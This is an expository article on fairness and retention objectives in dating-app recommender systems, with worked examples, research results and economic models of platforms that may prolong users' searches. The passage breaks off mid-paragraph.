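Proportional exposure is less of a compromise than it seems because it counts appeal twice. Clara is shown three times as often as Dana and gets three times as many matches per showing, so she gets nine times as many matches. With equal exposure she would get three times as many, which is the ratio Ben's tastes alone produce.

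Envy-freeness comes from fair division, the study of how to share resources. A split of exposure is envy-free if no user would expect more matches with another user's exposure than with their own. Clara and Dana both want as much of Ben's attention as they can get, so only an equal split is envy-free. Clara still gets more matches, but Dana doesn't envy her under this definition, because Dana would expect no more matches from Clara's half than from her own.

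When viewers differ, envy-freeness no longer requires equal exposure. Suppose Ben, Karl and Tom each have one place. Clara has a 0.4 chance of matching with Ben and no chance with the others, while Dana has a 0.2 chance with each man. If Clara gets Ben's place and Dana gets the other two, each woman can expect 0.4 matches and neither would gain by swapping, although Dana has twice the exposure. Showing both women equally often to every man would produce 0.5 expected matches in total instead of 0.8.

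Equal treatment of groups means giving each group the same average exposure. If Clara and Dana are each the only member of a different ethnic group, each gets half the exposure, which produces 0.20 matches. If they belong to the same group, the standard doesn't limit how exposure is split between them, so the app could give all of it to Clara.

A company can also build fairness into the objective by maximising the product of users' expected matches instead of the sum. Economists call this product Nash social welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. If Clara's share of the exposure is *x*, the product is:

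**0.3x × 0.1(1 − x) = 0.03 × x(1 − x)**

The product is largest when *x* is one half, whatever the two probabilities are. The product rule therefore gives the envy-free split, which reduces matches by a third. It would also give the envy-free division in the example with three men.

### Places on a list as a resource

Tomita and Yokoyama (2024), in *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets*, apply these ideas to a whole dating market. In their model, both men and women receive ranked lists, and users share the places on other people's lists, with higher places worth more. They try two assumptions about how attention falls with rank. The common one is that a user looks at position *k* with probability 1/*k*, which gives the tenth profile a 10% chance of being seen. In the other, attention falls more slowly, with probability 1/log₂(*k* + 1), and the tenth profile has a 29% chance.

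The app may randomise its lists. Each list is then a table of probabilities, with a row for every candidate and a column for every position, in which each row and each column adds up to 1. For Ben and Clara, the model gives:

**probability of a match = p × (chance that Ben looks at Clara's profile) × (chance that Clara looks at Ben's)**

Here *p* is the product of each user's probability of liking the other after looking. A user's payoff is their expected number of matches, with no reduction for having too many.

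A recommendation policy is doubly envy-free if no man envies another man's places on the women's lists and no woman envies another woman's places on the men's. Such a policy always exists, because the app could put everyone in random order. But random order wastes places on people who have no chance with the viewer.

Avoiding envy sometimes reduces the expected number of matches only slightly. In a version of the researchers' example, Ben and Karl would both certainly like Clara. She would certainly like Karl and would like Ben with probability 0.9. She always looks at the first man on her list and looks at the second half of the time. Putting Karl first gives 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 expected matches, but Ben would expect 0.9 matches instead of 0.45 if he had Karl's place. If the app tosses a coin for first place, Karl expects 0.75 matches and Ben 0.675, for a total of 1.425. The coin toss raises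 Ben's expected matches by half and lowers the total by less than 2%.

### From the sum to the product

The researchers' social-welfare method looks for the lists that produce the most matches. Finding the best lists for both sides at once is hard, because the value of Clara's place on Ben's list depends on whether she is likely to see him. In each of 100 rounds, the software therefore holds the women's lists fixed and moves the men's lists a tenth of the way towards the best response, then does the reverse. The resulting lists may be good but not the best possible.

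The Nash method uses the same procedure but maximises the product of the women's matches when it adjusts the men's lists, and the product of the men's matches when it adjusts the women's. To do this, the software divides the value of each place in a list by the number of matches its holder already expects. A place that would add 0.01 matches counts ten times as much for a woman who expects 0.1 matches as for one who expects 1.

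The case where everyone looks only at the top profile shows most easily why maximizing the product leads to envy-freeness. At the maximum, each top place goes to the woman whose matches it would increase by the largest percentage, because otherwise moving part of it to her would raise the product. So each of Clara's places provides at least as large a percentage of her matches as it would of Dana's. Together, Clara's places provide 100% of her matches, so they would give Dana at most 100% of the matches she already has, and Dana has no reason to envy her.

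The argument holds only approximately for longer lists, since a woman can't occupy two positions on the same list. If people look at up to *K* profiles, Tomita and Yokoyama prove that any remaining envy is small when every user belongs to a group of at least *K* + 1 people with nearly identical match probabilities. That condition is plausible for most users of a large app, but less so for its most popular person.

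*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, the extended version of their article, adds a parameter, α, for choosing a point between the two methods. For each side, the software maximises:

**(1/α) × sum of (each user's expected matches)^α**

When α is 1, the objective is total matches, and as α approaches 0, the result approaches the Nash solution. In the example with Clara, Dana and Ben, the ratio of Clara's exposure to Dana's is 3 raised to the power α/(1 − α). When α is 0.2, Clara gets about 1.3 times Dana's exposure, and the total is 0.21 matches. At 0.5 she gets three times as much, the same split as under the proportional rule. At 0.8 she gets 81 times as much, so a company that chose 0.8 expecting a mildly fair result would give Clara almost all the exposure.

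The original methods are slow. With 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, the software has to choose 468,750 probabilities. The extended article speeds this up with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts with a table of positive numbers that are larger for more valuable placements. It rescales every row to add up to 1, then every column, and repeats until all the rows and columns add up to nearly 1. The slow methods took over 1,000 seconds with 50 or 75 people on the larger side. Excluding tuning time, the fast versions took about 200 seconds with 200 or 300 people on that side, which is still far fewer than a national dating app would have.

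### What fairness cost in the experiments

The first experiments use invented preferences, with 75 users on one side and 50 on the other. A setting, λ, controls how much people's preferences agree. At 0 every preference is individual, and at 1 everyone ranks the other side identically. An envious pair is a user and another user on the same side whom they envy. The table gives averages over ten trials in which attention falls slowly down the list.

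| Agreement (λ) | Matches: social-welfare method | Matches: Nash method | Matches: ranking by match probability | Envious pairs: social-welfare method | Envious pairs: Nash method | Envious pairs: ranking by match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 | 136.0 | 132.9 | 21 | 0.1 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 100.5 | 84 | 0.2 | 1,339 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 88.2 | 738 | 0.7 | 2,889 |
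| 0.8 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 2,465 | 2.1 | 3,748 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 79.6 | 3,877 | 2.5 | 3,877 |

The Nash method removes nearly all envy in every case. The share of matches it loses relative to the social-welfare method grows as people agree more, from almost nothing when tastes are individual to 12% when λ is 0.8. Many apps probably use something closer to the conventional ranking by match probability than to the social-welfare method. Compared with that ranking, the Nash method produces more matches and less envy until agreement becomes strong. It also had the lowest Gini coefficient for users' expected matches.

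When everyone agrees completely, there are 3,877 envious pairs if every user except the least popular person on each side envies everyone more popular. Those two people envy nobody because no viewer in the simulation would like them, so they have no chance of a match in any position and fair exposure can't help them.

The researchers also used data from a Japanese dating platform and from speed-dating events held between 2002 and 2004. The Japanese sample has 200 men and 200 women, chosen because they had interacted with each other relatively often. The speed-dating sample has 274 people of one sex and 277 of the other, but each met only about ten people, so the software had to estimate over 95% of the preferences from the ones it had. In this table, attention again falls slowly, and there is one Gini coefficient for each sex.

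| Method | Japan: matches | Japan: envious pairs | Japan: Gini | Speed dating: matches | Speed dating: envious pairs | Speed dating: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by match probability | 106.0 | 1,373 | 0.55, 0.62 | 178.6 | 11,459 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Repeated pairing | 96.8 | 246 | 0.52, 0.55 | 180.5 | 1,754 | 0.47, 0.48 |
| Social welfare, slow | 111.4 | 765 | 0.52, 0.60 | not run | not run | not run |
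| Nash, slow | 90.4 | 45 | 0.38, 0.48 | not run | not run | not run |
| Social welfare, fast | 96.6 | 3,634 | 0.55, 0.64 | 160.0 | 8,460 | 0.52, 0.53 |
| α = 0.2, fast | 86.4 | 74 | 0.42, 0.51 | 148.6 | 376 | 0.41, 0.43 |
| Nash, fast | 79.0 | 61 | 0.40, 0.49 | 132.0 | 35 | 0.40, 0.42 |

The Nash method's match numbers are less competitive than Tomita and Yokoyama claim. On the Japanese data, the slow version produced 19% fewer matches than the social-welfare method and 15% fewer than the conventional ranking. On the speed-dating data, the fast version produced 26% fewer matches than the conventional ranking. Setting α to 0.2 looks like a better tradeoff there, since it removed 97% of the envious pairs with a 17% loss in matches.

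Repeated pairing, a simpler method, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total match probability and puts each person's partner first on their list. It then excludes those pairs and repeats the process for second place. On the speed-dating data, it produced the most matches of any method tested and far less envy than the conventional ranking. It works well when the two sides are about equal in number, but with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, a third of the larger side goes unpaired in each round. With λ at 0.8, it left 1,557 envious pairs, nearly all on the larger side, which is a serious drawback for apps with far more men than women.

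The size of the loss also depends on how users read lists. If attention falls as 1/*k*, the slow Nash method comes within 5% of the conventional ranking on the Japanese data, and the fast version equals it on the speed-dating data, where both produce 51 matches and repeated pairing produces 83.

Counting envious pairs also leaves out how much anyone would gain from a swap. In the Japanese sample, there are 79,600 possible cases of one person envying another of the same sex, so the 765 cases under the social-welfare method are about 1% of the total. All these results come from simulations that treat the estimated preferences as true. No one has reported a live test of the Nash method.

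### Objections to sharing exposure

Fairness standards that depend on predicted appeal can be circular. Dana's estimated probability of 0.1 may be low because the app has rarely shown her to men who would like her, and proportional exposure would then keep her exposure low because it was low before. If her true probability is 0.2, the proportional rule would give her a quarter of the exposure when she deserved two-fifths by its own standard.

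The product rule is less vulnerable because halving all of Dana's estimated probabilities halves the product for every possible division, which leaves the best division for her side of the market unchanged. The rule can still go wrong if the app misjudges which men would like her. When the researchers tested their methods with random errors in the preferences, the Nash method still produced very little envy. Under many of the other methods, envy fell as the errors grew, presumably because worse predictions made the lists more random. But random errors, unlike errors from biased exposure, don't count against the same people every time.

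Giving one user exposure also uses another user's attention. Splitting exposure equally between Clara and Dana lowers Ben's chance of a match from 0.3 to 0.2. In Tomita and Yokoyama's model, the lists that maximise total matches also give each user the best list they could have, given everyone else's, but fairer lists no longer guarantee this.

Tomita sides with the viewer, arguing that a user who gets a worse list is being "sacrificed for other candidates' opportunities". Tomita designed MODE to preserve, as far as possible, the guarantee that no user could gain by changing only their own list. Lists that provide this guarantee for everyone at once form a Nash equilibrium.

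This standard protects Ben but does little for Dana. She benefits only if Clara attracts so many men that the best list for Ben puts Dana first. In the example, that happens when his chance with Clara falls below 0.1. Congestion can therefore reduce the conflict between Ben's and Dana's interests, but some conflict remains while Clara still has time to answer.

Another objection is that users can't see their exposure. Dana knows how many likes and matches she gets, but not how often the app showed her or Clara. Tomita and Yokoyama define envy by what users would want if they could compare their places, so the company or an auditor has to test for it rather than rely on users to report it. Dana can lose matches without knowing why, and she has a reasonable complaint even if she never makes it. The researchers' commercial argument, that unfairness damages satisfaction and a platform's reputation,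 is weaker when users can't see the unfairness. Fair exposure also doesn't by itself keep users on an app.

### Race and other groups

Individual fairness can miss a pattern that affects a whole group. In *Debiasing Desire*, an early treatment of the problem, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) reviewed popular American dating and hookup platforms and objected to filters that let users exclude people by race and to algorithms that pair people of the same race. Their proposed remedies, as Lefkowitz (2018) reported for Cornell University, include describing users by categories other than race, posting inclusive community messages and writing algorithms that do not discriminate. *Debiasing Desire* argues that design changes can reduce bias without overriding people's freedom to choose.

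Later experimental work supports the idea that design affects these choices. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos built a simulated dating website and found that swiping and displayed match scores led to racially biased choices, even among people who said they had not considered race. If the interface can produce this bias, an app's like rates reflect its design as well as its users' tastes, and so does the appeal it predicts from those rates.

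Auditors have trouble measuring group bias from outside. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) describes an audit that used one researcher's account to request a list of 100 profiles every 15 minutes for a week. The 672 lists contained 4,407 different profiles. Software estimated each person's race from their photograph, a crude method, and classified 13% as Black. Whether the lists seemed biased, and in which direction, depended on the assumption about how users' attention declines down a list.

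Which group gets more exposure can depend on how attention is assumed to vary with position. Suppose one group holds positions 1 and 10 and another holds positions 2 and 3. If position *k* receives 1/*k* units of attention, the first group gets 1.1 units and the second gets 0.83. If each user instead looks at only the first three profiles, the first group gets one view per user and the second gets two.

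The most important legal test so far concerns Breeze, a Dutch app with about 30,000 monthly users. It shows each user a handful of profiles a day and, when two people match, arranges a date instead of a chat. Some users complained that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. A Breeze analyst suspected that the algorithm "reinforces human prejudices", according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, and the company asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could intervene.

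*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the Institute's decision of September 2023. The Institute found no direct discrimination because Breeze's algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. But the algorithm favoured profiles that were likely to lead to a match, and Breeze believed that its mostly light-skinned users tended to prefer people of their own ethnicity. The Institute accepted that dark-skinned users were therefore shown less often and found this to be indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. It decided that Breeze had to correct the effect and that doing so would not count as positive discrimination.

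The decision is advisory and rests on Breeze's suspicions rather than a statistical test. The Institute also did not consider whether Breeze could justify its algorithm. Under Dutch law, indirect discrimination is legal if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have met these conditions, but expect necessity to be the hardest to meet. Showing that the algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions would not be enough, because a less harmful algorithm might do nearly as well. Methods with an adjustable α could make such alternatives easier to find.

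The Institute held that users may have ethnic preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. In *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (2024), a draft of the same analysis, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce those preferences. If it may, they reason, a less popular group has a weaker claim to exposure. But in the example with Clara and Dana, exposure in proportion to appeal turns a threefold difference in appeal into a ninefold difference in matches, which suggests that it already amplifies preferences.

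Equal average exposure for each group, known as demographic parity, avoids that problem but can make recommendations less accurate. It can also make an app look discriminatory when it isn't. If members of one group find partners quickly and leave, the app will show them less often without harming them. Conditional demographic parity accounts for this by comparing only people who are equally active. But each further condition, such as age or height, splits users into smaller groups, which eventually become too small to compare reliably.

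European data law is another obstacle. Companies need to know users' ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but the General Data Protection Regulation generally bans processing that information. A company can ask for explicit consent, but the users who agree may not be typical. The EU's AI Act allows such processing to correct bias in high-risk systems, a category that does not include dating apps.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest reducing popularity bias instead, which requires no data on ethnicity. A 2011 proposal would make every recommendation mutual, so that someone who sees ten profiles appears to those same ten people. This limits how often the app can show a popular user, but it doesn't guarantee that an unpopular one appears at all. Equal exposure could also hide segregation if the app showed dark-skinned users as often as everyone else but mostly to each other.

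Groups can also differ in the quality of the recommendations they receive. *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness* (2024) divides users of a real dating service by how much of their activity involves the opposite gender. Several algorithms gave better recommendations to the majority, who interacted mostly with the opposite gender, than to the minorities. Weighting users differently in training and re-ranking the recommendations made them much fairer while maintaining their overall usefulness.

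Language models can rate compatibility directly from written profiles, which raises the problem in a new form. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested five families of models on real profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com, changing only the stated caste and income. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings generally fell as the distance between castes grew, with an extra penalty for Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom.

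The researchers asked the models to judge social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste, so some of the low ratings may be accurate predictions of how families would react. An app that ranked people by these ratings would still give Dalits less exposure to other castes.

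## Keeping users as the objective

Many dating apps depend on subscriptions, so a company may care more about how many people stay than about how evenly it divides exposure. Retention is the share of users who are still on the platform after a given time. If 1,000 people log in during February and 700 of them log in again in March, monthly retention is 70%. The other 300 have churned, the industry's word for leaving.

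Whether a user counts as retained depends on the interval measured. Someone who opens the app only on Sundays counts as lost by a next-day measure but retained by a monthly one. Retention also doesn't reflect how much people use the app. Under a monthly measure, someone who spent two minutes on the app in March counts the same as someone who swiped for an hour every night, so a change that doubled swipes could leave retention unchanged.

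A user who keeps returning isn't necessarily satisfied. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, surveyed people about recommended videos on a large social media platform and tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model without survey answers got 78% of cases right. Adding people's answers on whether a video had been worth their time did not change its accuracy, while adding how likely they said they were to return for similar posts raised it to 83%. The gap between satisfaction and retention could be much larger on a dating app, because a very satisfied user may have no reason to return.

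### Fewer matches, more departures

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi et al., 2026) proposes retention as the objective for dating apps and supports it with records from a large Japanese platform. For people who logged in during February 2025, the researchers counted each person's matches that month and checked for a login in March. Users with few matches were much more likely not to return in March, and the first few matches made far more difference to retention than later ones. The researchers conclude that an app that maximises total matches gives too many to people who would have stayed anyway.

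Part of this pattern would exist even if matches had no effect on anyone's decision to stay. Someone who quit on 3 February had only three days to collect matches. Heavy users also get more matches and are more likely to still be using the app the next month. Giving people an extra match would therefore probably keep fewer of them than the data suggest.

### How MRet scores a candidate

The Matching for Retention (MRet) method estimates a retention curve for each user from their profile and history. The curve, *f*(*m*), gives the probability that the user stays after getting *m* matches. MRet then ranks candidates by how much showing each one would raise both the viewer's and the candidate's chances of staying.

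Suppose Ben's list has one place. Clara is popular and would match with him with probability 0.5, but another match would raise her chance of staying by only 0.005. Dana has hardly any matches. She would match with him with probability 0.3, and a match would raise her chance of staying by 0.2. A match with either woman would raise Ben's chance by 0.05. The expected gains are:

**Clara: 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.005) = 0.0275**
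**Dana: 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.075**

The app shows Dana, and would do so as long as her probability of matching with Ben was above 0.11. This lowers Ben's own expected gain from 0.025 to 0.015. Kishimoto and colleagues note that men are often the paying customers, so a company might give Ben's gain extra weight. In this example, it would have to give his gain nearly six times its normal weight before the app showed Clara instead.

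If Dana would stay on the app no matter what, her own gain would be zero and the app would show Clara. MRet therefore does the least for loyal users, even those with no matches, so it is quite different from a fairness rule.

MRet assumes that every retention curve is concave, meaning that each additional match adds no more than the one before. If Dana's first match raises her chance of staying by 0.2, her second can raise it by at most 0.2. Formally, for any two numbers of matches and any weight θ between 0 and 1:

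**f(θm₁ + (1 − θ)m₂) ≥ θf(m₁) + (1 − θ)f(m₂)**

This complicates lists with several places, because the value of one match to Ben depends on how many others the list brings him. Finding the best list would mean comparing whole lists, which is impractical on a large app. MRet instead gives each candidate a separate score and sorts by it:

**score = f_viewer(m_viewer + A × r) ÷ A + f_candidate(m_candidate + r) − f_candidate(m_candidate)**

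Here *r* is the probability of a match and *A* is the total attention the list receives, which is about 2.28 for five places if position *k* gets 1/*k*. The first term calculates the value to Ben as if everyone on the list were as likely to match with him as this candidate is, and dividing by *A* gives her share of that value. If the list has only one place, *A* is 1 and the score ranks candidates as in the example, provided the curves are straight over a single match.

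When the curves are concave, sorting by this score maximises a lower bound on the true gain. In a small simulation with 20 people on each side, this method performed almost identically to a search through every possible list.

### The comparison with FairCo

Kishimoto and colleagues compared MRet with ranking by match probability, random lists and a fairness method called FairCo. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, developed FairCo and tested it on news and film rankings. It aims for exposure in proportion to merit, one of several possible definitions of a fair share. In the dating version, a woman's merit is her average probability of matching, and FairCo adds a bonus for those who have had too little exposure:

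**score = match probability + λ × shortfall**

Each woman's ratio is her exposure so far divided by her merit, and her shortfall is how far that ratio falls below the highest anyone has. If Clara has had 6 units of exposure and her merit is 0.3, her ratio is 20. If Dana has had 1 unit and her merit is 0.1, her ratio is 10. If Clara's ratio is the highest, Dana's shortfall is 10.

The setting λ controls how much weight FairCo gives to fairness. Kishimoto and colleagues set it to 100, which would give Dana a bonus of 1,000. A match probability cannot exceed 1, so at that setting the likelihood of a match has almost no effect on FairCo's recommendations.

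### Two simulations

The first simulation had 1,000 invented users on each side. At each of 2,000 steps, one user received a list of five people, and every user had a 0.2% chance of having to decide whether to leave. A user who stayed for the whole run would make this decision about four times. The probability of staying depended on the user's matches so far and on how many matches that user needed to be satisfied.

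Ranking by match probability produced far more matches than any other method, and random lists produced the fewest, yet the two retained almost the same share of users. MRet retained the most users, with only about 70% as many matches as ranking by match probability. The retention rates appear in graphs, without exact figures. Even at its best setting, λ = 0.1, FairCo retained fewer users than MRet, as did a version that aimed for equal exposure.

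FairCo spread matches in a broadly similar way to a version of MRet that knew the true retention curves, but the two differed in who got them. FairCo gave some users more matches than they needed and others fewer, while most users who remained under MRet had at least enough.

MRet had a large advantage here because the simulated users left only when they got too few matches, and the software could predict how many each user needed. The result shows that total matches and retention can diverge. How far they diverge on a real app depends on why people leave.

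The second simulation replaced the invented preferences with data from the Japanese platform, though the users' behaviour was still simulated. It covered 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had relatively many interactions. The researchers used recorded outcomes where they had them and estimated match probabilities for the other pairs. For the retention curves, they took 60,000 separate records, sorted men and women into five clusters each, and calculated how often people in each cluster stayed on the platform with a given number of matches.

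MRet again retained the most users, but ranking by match probability came second, ahead of both FairCo and random lists. Most pairs had almost no chance of matching, so lists that gave little weight to compatibility consisted mostly of people the user was very unlikely to match with. Kishimoto and colleagues report testing other λ values only on the synthetic data, so a milder version of FairCo might have done better here.

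MRet kept its lead even though some of the real retention curves were not concave, but the lead depended on having enough data. With 2,000 training records, MRet performed about as well as ranking by match probability. It needed 16,000 to come close to the version given the true curves.

Although the simulation uses real records, it may overstate how much an extra match encourages someone to stay. It assumes that a user given an extra match becomes as likely to stay as real users who had the same number. This overstates the effect if some of those real users had more matches because they stayed.

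### A live test on a job site

The closest thing to a field test comes from Wantedly Visit, a job platform where recruiters invite candidates to talk. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a simpler rule that moved candidates up the rankings if they had received fewer than three recent invitations and had a reasonable chance of matching. Candidates who already appeared often got a smaller boost. For four weeks from 10 November 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the new rankings and about as many saw the old ones.

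Candidates shown by the new rankings had 4.3% lower odds of leaving (p = 0.128). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% lower to 1% higher, so the test is inconclusive. Matches were 5.4% higher, also not a statistically significant difference, and there was no sign that companies became more likely to leave.

The design may have hidden some of the effect. Each group had between 20,000 and 21,000 candidates, but around 14,000 of them appeared to recruiters in both groups, so the comparison was largely between the same people. Among candidates who appeared to only one group, the odds of leaving were 5.2% lower, but the smaller sample made this estimate even less certain. The study also counted anyone who logged in at least once during the four weeks as retained, even if they never came back after the first morning.

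### Two people who leave

Suppose Ben deletes the app because he has met someone through it, while Karl deletes it because he has given up. A plain retention measure counts both as losses. The Japanese data have the same flaw, because they count anyone who did not log in during March as lost, whatever the reason.

*Positive Customer Churn* (2019) calls it positive churn when customers leave, as Ben did, because the service delivered what it promised. Weight-loss programmes also lose customers this way. The article uses usage records and surveys of 1,369 online-dating customers to argue that companies need to analyse positive and negative churn separately.

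Successful exits are too common to ignore. In a 2019 survey by Pew Research Center (2020), 30% of American adults had used online dating, and 12% had married or been in a committed relationship with someone they first met that way, or about two in five of those who had used it. This figure covers years of dating, so it doesn't measure what share of any month's departures are successful.

Counting these people as losses may also distort the retention curve. Users with several matches are presumably more likely to find a partner than users with none, and if they then leave, retention looks lower at high match counts. Some of the flattening that Kishimoto and colleagues found could come from couples leaving. An app that used the curve to value matches would then undervalue later ones.

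MRet uses only the number of matches people have, so it can't favour or avoid the pairs most likely to last. A more detailed model with the same objective might avoid them. If it predicted that Ben and Dana would become a couple and delete the app, it would count their match as the loss of two users and show Ben someone else, even if nobody at the company meant to prolong anyone's search.

### Asking people why they left

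Hinge has tried to tell the two kinds of departure apart. Its data lead, Devin Markell, described combining usage records with surveys in *Hinge’s “good churn” connects 50,000 dates a week*, an undated article from Mixpanel, which sells analytics software. In the article's hypothetical example, 20% of users leave in a month, 70% of them because they have started dating someone from the app. Retention is 80%, but only 6% of users have left for other reasons.

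Asking users why they left would distinguish those who found a partner from those who gave up, but many people don't answer. INFORMS's *It's not you, it's me* (2018), a press release about research on customers in general, describes some who end the relationship openly and others who leave silently. Suppose 30 users leave with a partner and 70 give up, and 60% of the first group answer the survey but only 20% of the second. The company gets 18 answers from users who found a partner and 14 from users who gave up, so it concludes that 56% of departures were successful when the true figure is 30%.

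Even when users accurately report why they left, a recommender may not be able to fix the problem. In a survey by Morning Consult (2024), women who had deleted a dating app cited safety concerns, an unenjoyable experience, finding a partner, and failing to connect with anyone. More matches would do little for someone who left because she felt unsafe, and might make things worse. Some users also leave only temporarily. Markell said that people who came back to Hinge after a relationship ended were often among its most effective users.

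The larger problem is users who stay without finding a partner. If the app counts only those who give up as losses, Tom, who has been searching for two years, still counts as a success. An objective that scores finding a partner the same as still looking doesn't reward the software for helping him. It would have to score finding a partner higher than staying, and retention data can't determine how much higher.

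One alternative is to maximise the total value that users can expect from their future matches. Ikegami (2026) proposes this in *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms* and applies it to a platform that matches doctors with short-term jobs. A good match counts for what it is worth to the pair, even if both then leave the platform permanently. Ikegami estimates that worth from which offers people accept. This is more reasonable for a day's work at a clinic than for a relationship, which may turn out very differently from what either person expected.

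## Whether a platform gains by prolonging the search

An app built to maximise retention might keep couples apart without anyone intending it. Many people suspect that dating companies do it on purpose. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) quotes a business ethicist, MacDonald, who thinks that the apps "may be stringing us along on a larger scale". The usual argument has four steps:

1. Users pay while they search, either with subscriptions or by looking at advertisements.
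2. A good match ends the search, and the payments stop.
3. The company can tell in advance which matches are good.
4. It therefore withholds them.

Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and every user has a 10% chance of leaving each month. The average user stays for 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 months and pays $300. If better recommendations raise the monthly chance of leaving to 20%, the average user stays for five months and pays $150.

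This calculation holds everything else fixed. People might pay $60 a month for an app that works twice as fast, which would bring the total back to $300. Happy couples might persuade their friends to join, and frustrated users might switch to a rival. Economists who have modeled some of these responses disagree about whether withholding pays, mostly because they make different assumptions about prices and competition.

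### A platform that recommends mismatches

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a monopoly platform whose users all agree on how desirable each person is. Each person's desirability is a number called their type. If two people of types *a* and *b* become a couple, each gets a benefit of *a* × *b*, so the more desirable someone is, the more they gain from a desirable partner. In each round, users pay a fee or put up with advertising, and the platform recommends one person to them. If both accept, they leave together. If either refuses, both can stay for another round. Some users also drop out at random, for instance because they met somebody elsewhere.

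The platform knows everyone's type and commits to a matching rule, which sets the probability that a user of one type meets a user of another. Users know the rule, so the platform isn't deceiving them. It only has to keep them willing to pay for the next round.

Under perfect sorting, which economists call positive assortative matching, users meet only people of their own type and accept the first one they see. When the two sides of the market are alike, this sorting produces the largest total benefit. Gieselmann proves that it also earns the platform the most if each type can be charged a separate, high enough fee, because the platform can then collect the whole value of the relationship in one round. Otherwise, the platform may earn more by recommending people whom users will refuse.

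In an example with invented numbers, popular users are type 2 and the rest are type 1. Each member of a couple gets the product of the two types, which is 4 in a popular couple, 2 in a mixed couple and 1 in a less popular couple. Three less popular users join for every popular one, hardly anyone drops out at random, and everybody pays 0.5 per round.

The platform can then show a popular user another popular person only a quarter of the time. Clara, who is popular, needs four rounds on average to find a popular partner. The relationship is worth 4 to her and she pays 2 in fees, which leaves her with 2. She would also get 2 by settling for a less popular man today, so she is just willing to keep looking. Less popular users meet each other half the time, so they need two rounds on average and pay 1, which is all the relationship is worth to them. Their other recommendations are popular people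 who turn them down.

The table compares this with other policies, counting one popular user and the three others who join with her.

| Policy | Rounds (popular user, others) | Platform's income | Left for the popular user | Left for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting, one fee of 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Mismatches, one fee of 0.5 | 4, 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Perfect sorting, personal fees of 4 and 1 | 1, 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
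| Mismatches, advertising instead of fees | 4, 2 | 7.07 | 2 | 0 |

If the platform must charge everyone the same fee, mismatches raise its income from 4 to 5 but leave popular users worse off. Personal fees bring in more and remove the delay, but they leave users with no net benefit. Clara is therefore better off with the slow app than with the fast one, so speed alone does not show how well a platform serves its users.

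The delay in this example only moves money from Clara to the platform. If more users dropped out at random, each extra round would also make some of them miss out on a relationship. With other fees and mixes of users, the platform does best when popular users sometimes accept less popular partners, so some couples leave mismatched as well as late. Gieselmann proves that with two types of users and a single fee, a platform never sorts users perfectly when it is profitable to serve both types.

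A single fee is a fairly realistic restriction. A separate price for every level of desirability would be complicated, and dating apps usually sell a few subscription tiers. Gieselmann also points out that Apple caps in-app purchases at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge over ten times as much.

The model also implies that better data need not lead to better recommendations. A platform that knows nothing about its users' types can only match them at random, but one that knows their types can choose exactly how many unsuitable people to show them.

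### Advertising and overconfident users

Advertising gives a platform another reason to spread the search over many rounds. Each extra advertisement in a round annoys a user more than the one before, but the advertiser pays the same for each. Showing ten advertisements in each of four rounds therefore earns the platform as much as showing forty in one round, and annoys the user less.

In one of Gieselmann's examples, the platform's advertising revenue per round is proportional to the square root of the nuisance to the user. If the platform earns √0.5 = 0.707 per round at a nuisance of 0.5, it earns 7.07 over the ten rounds in the table (four for the popular user and two for each of the others). With perfect sorting, it would earn at most 5 from advertising, even if it could adjust the nuisance to each type. Advertising's advantage over personal fees depends on what advertisers pay. If they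 paid half as much, the platform would earn about 3.5 over the ten rounds, less than under any of the policies with fees.

Overconfident users are the one group in the model who misunderstand their situation. Suppose Karl is type 1 but firmly believes he is type 2. He refuses less popular women, popular women refuse him, and he keeps paying until he drops out. Assume 5% of users drop out before each round. If the platform charged popular users the full 4, Karl would see no point in holding out and would accept anyone. It therefore reduces the fee for popular users, and for those who think they are popular, to about 1.9. Popular users still leave after one round and pay less than half as much. Karl pays for 19 rounds on average, about 36 in total, and never finds a partner.

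This policy becomes profitable under Gieselmann's formula, with the same mix of users as before, once about 2% of less popular users are overconfident. But that result assumes Karl learns nothing from 19 rounds of rejection. If most people became discouraged or lowered their expectations after three or four rounds, the platform would gain much less.

### Quick introductions and poor fit

People's tastes also differ. In *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024) study a monopoly platform in a market where nobody is more popular than anyone else. They place people's tastes around a circle, and the closer two people are, the better they fit. The platform can tell whether two people are within a certain distance and introduces only those who are. The couple leave the app, gradually learn how well they fit, and either stay together or separate. New users search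 for free, but anyone who comes back pays a fee.

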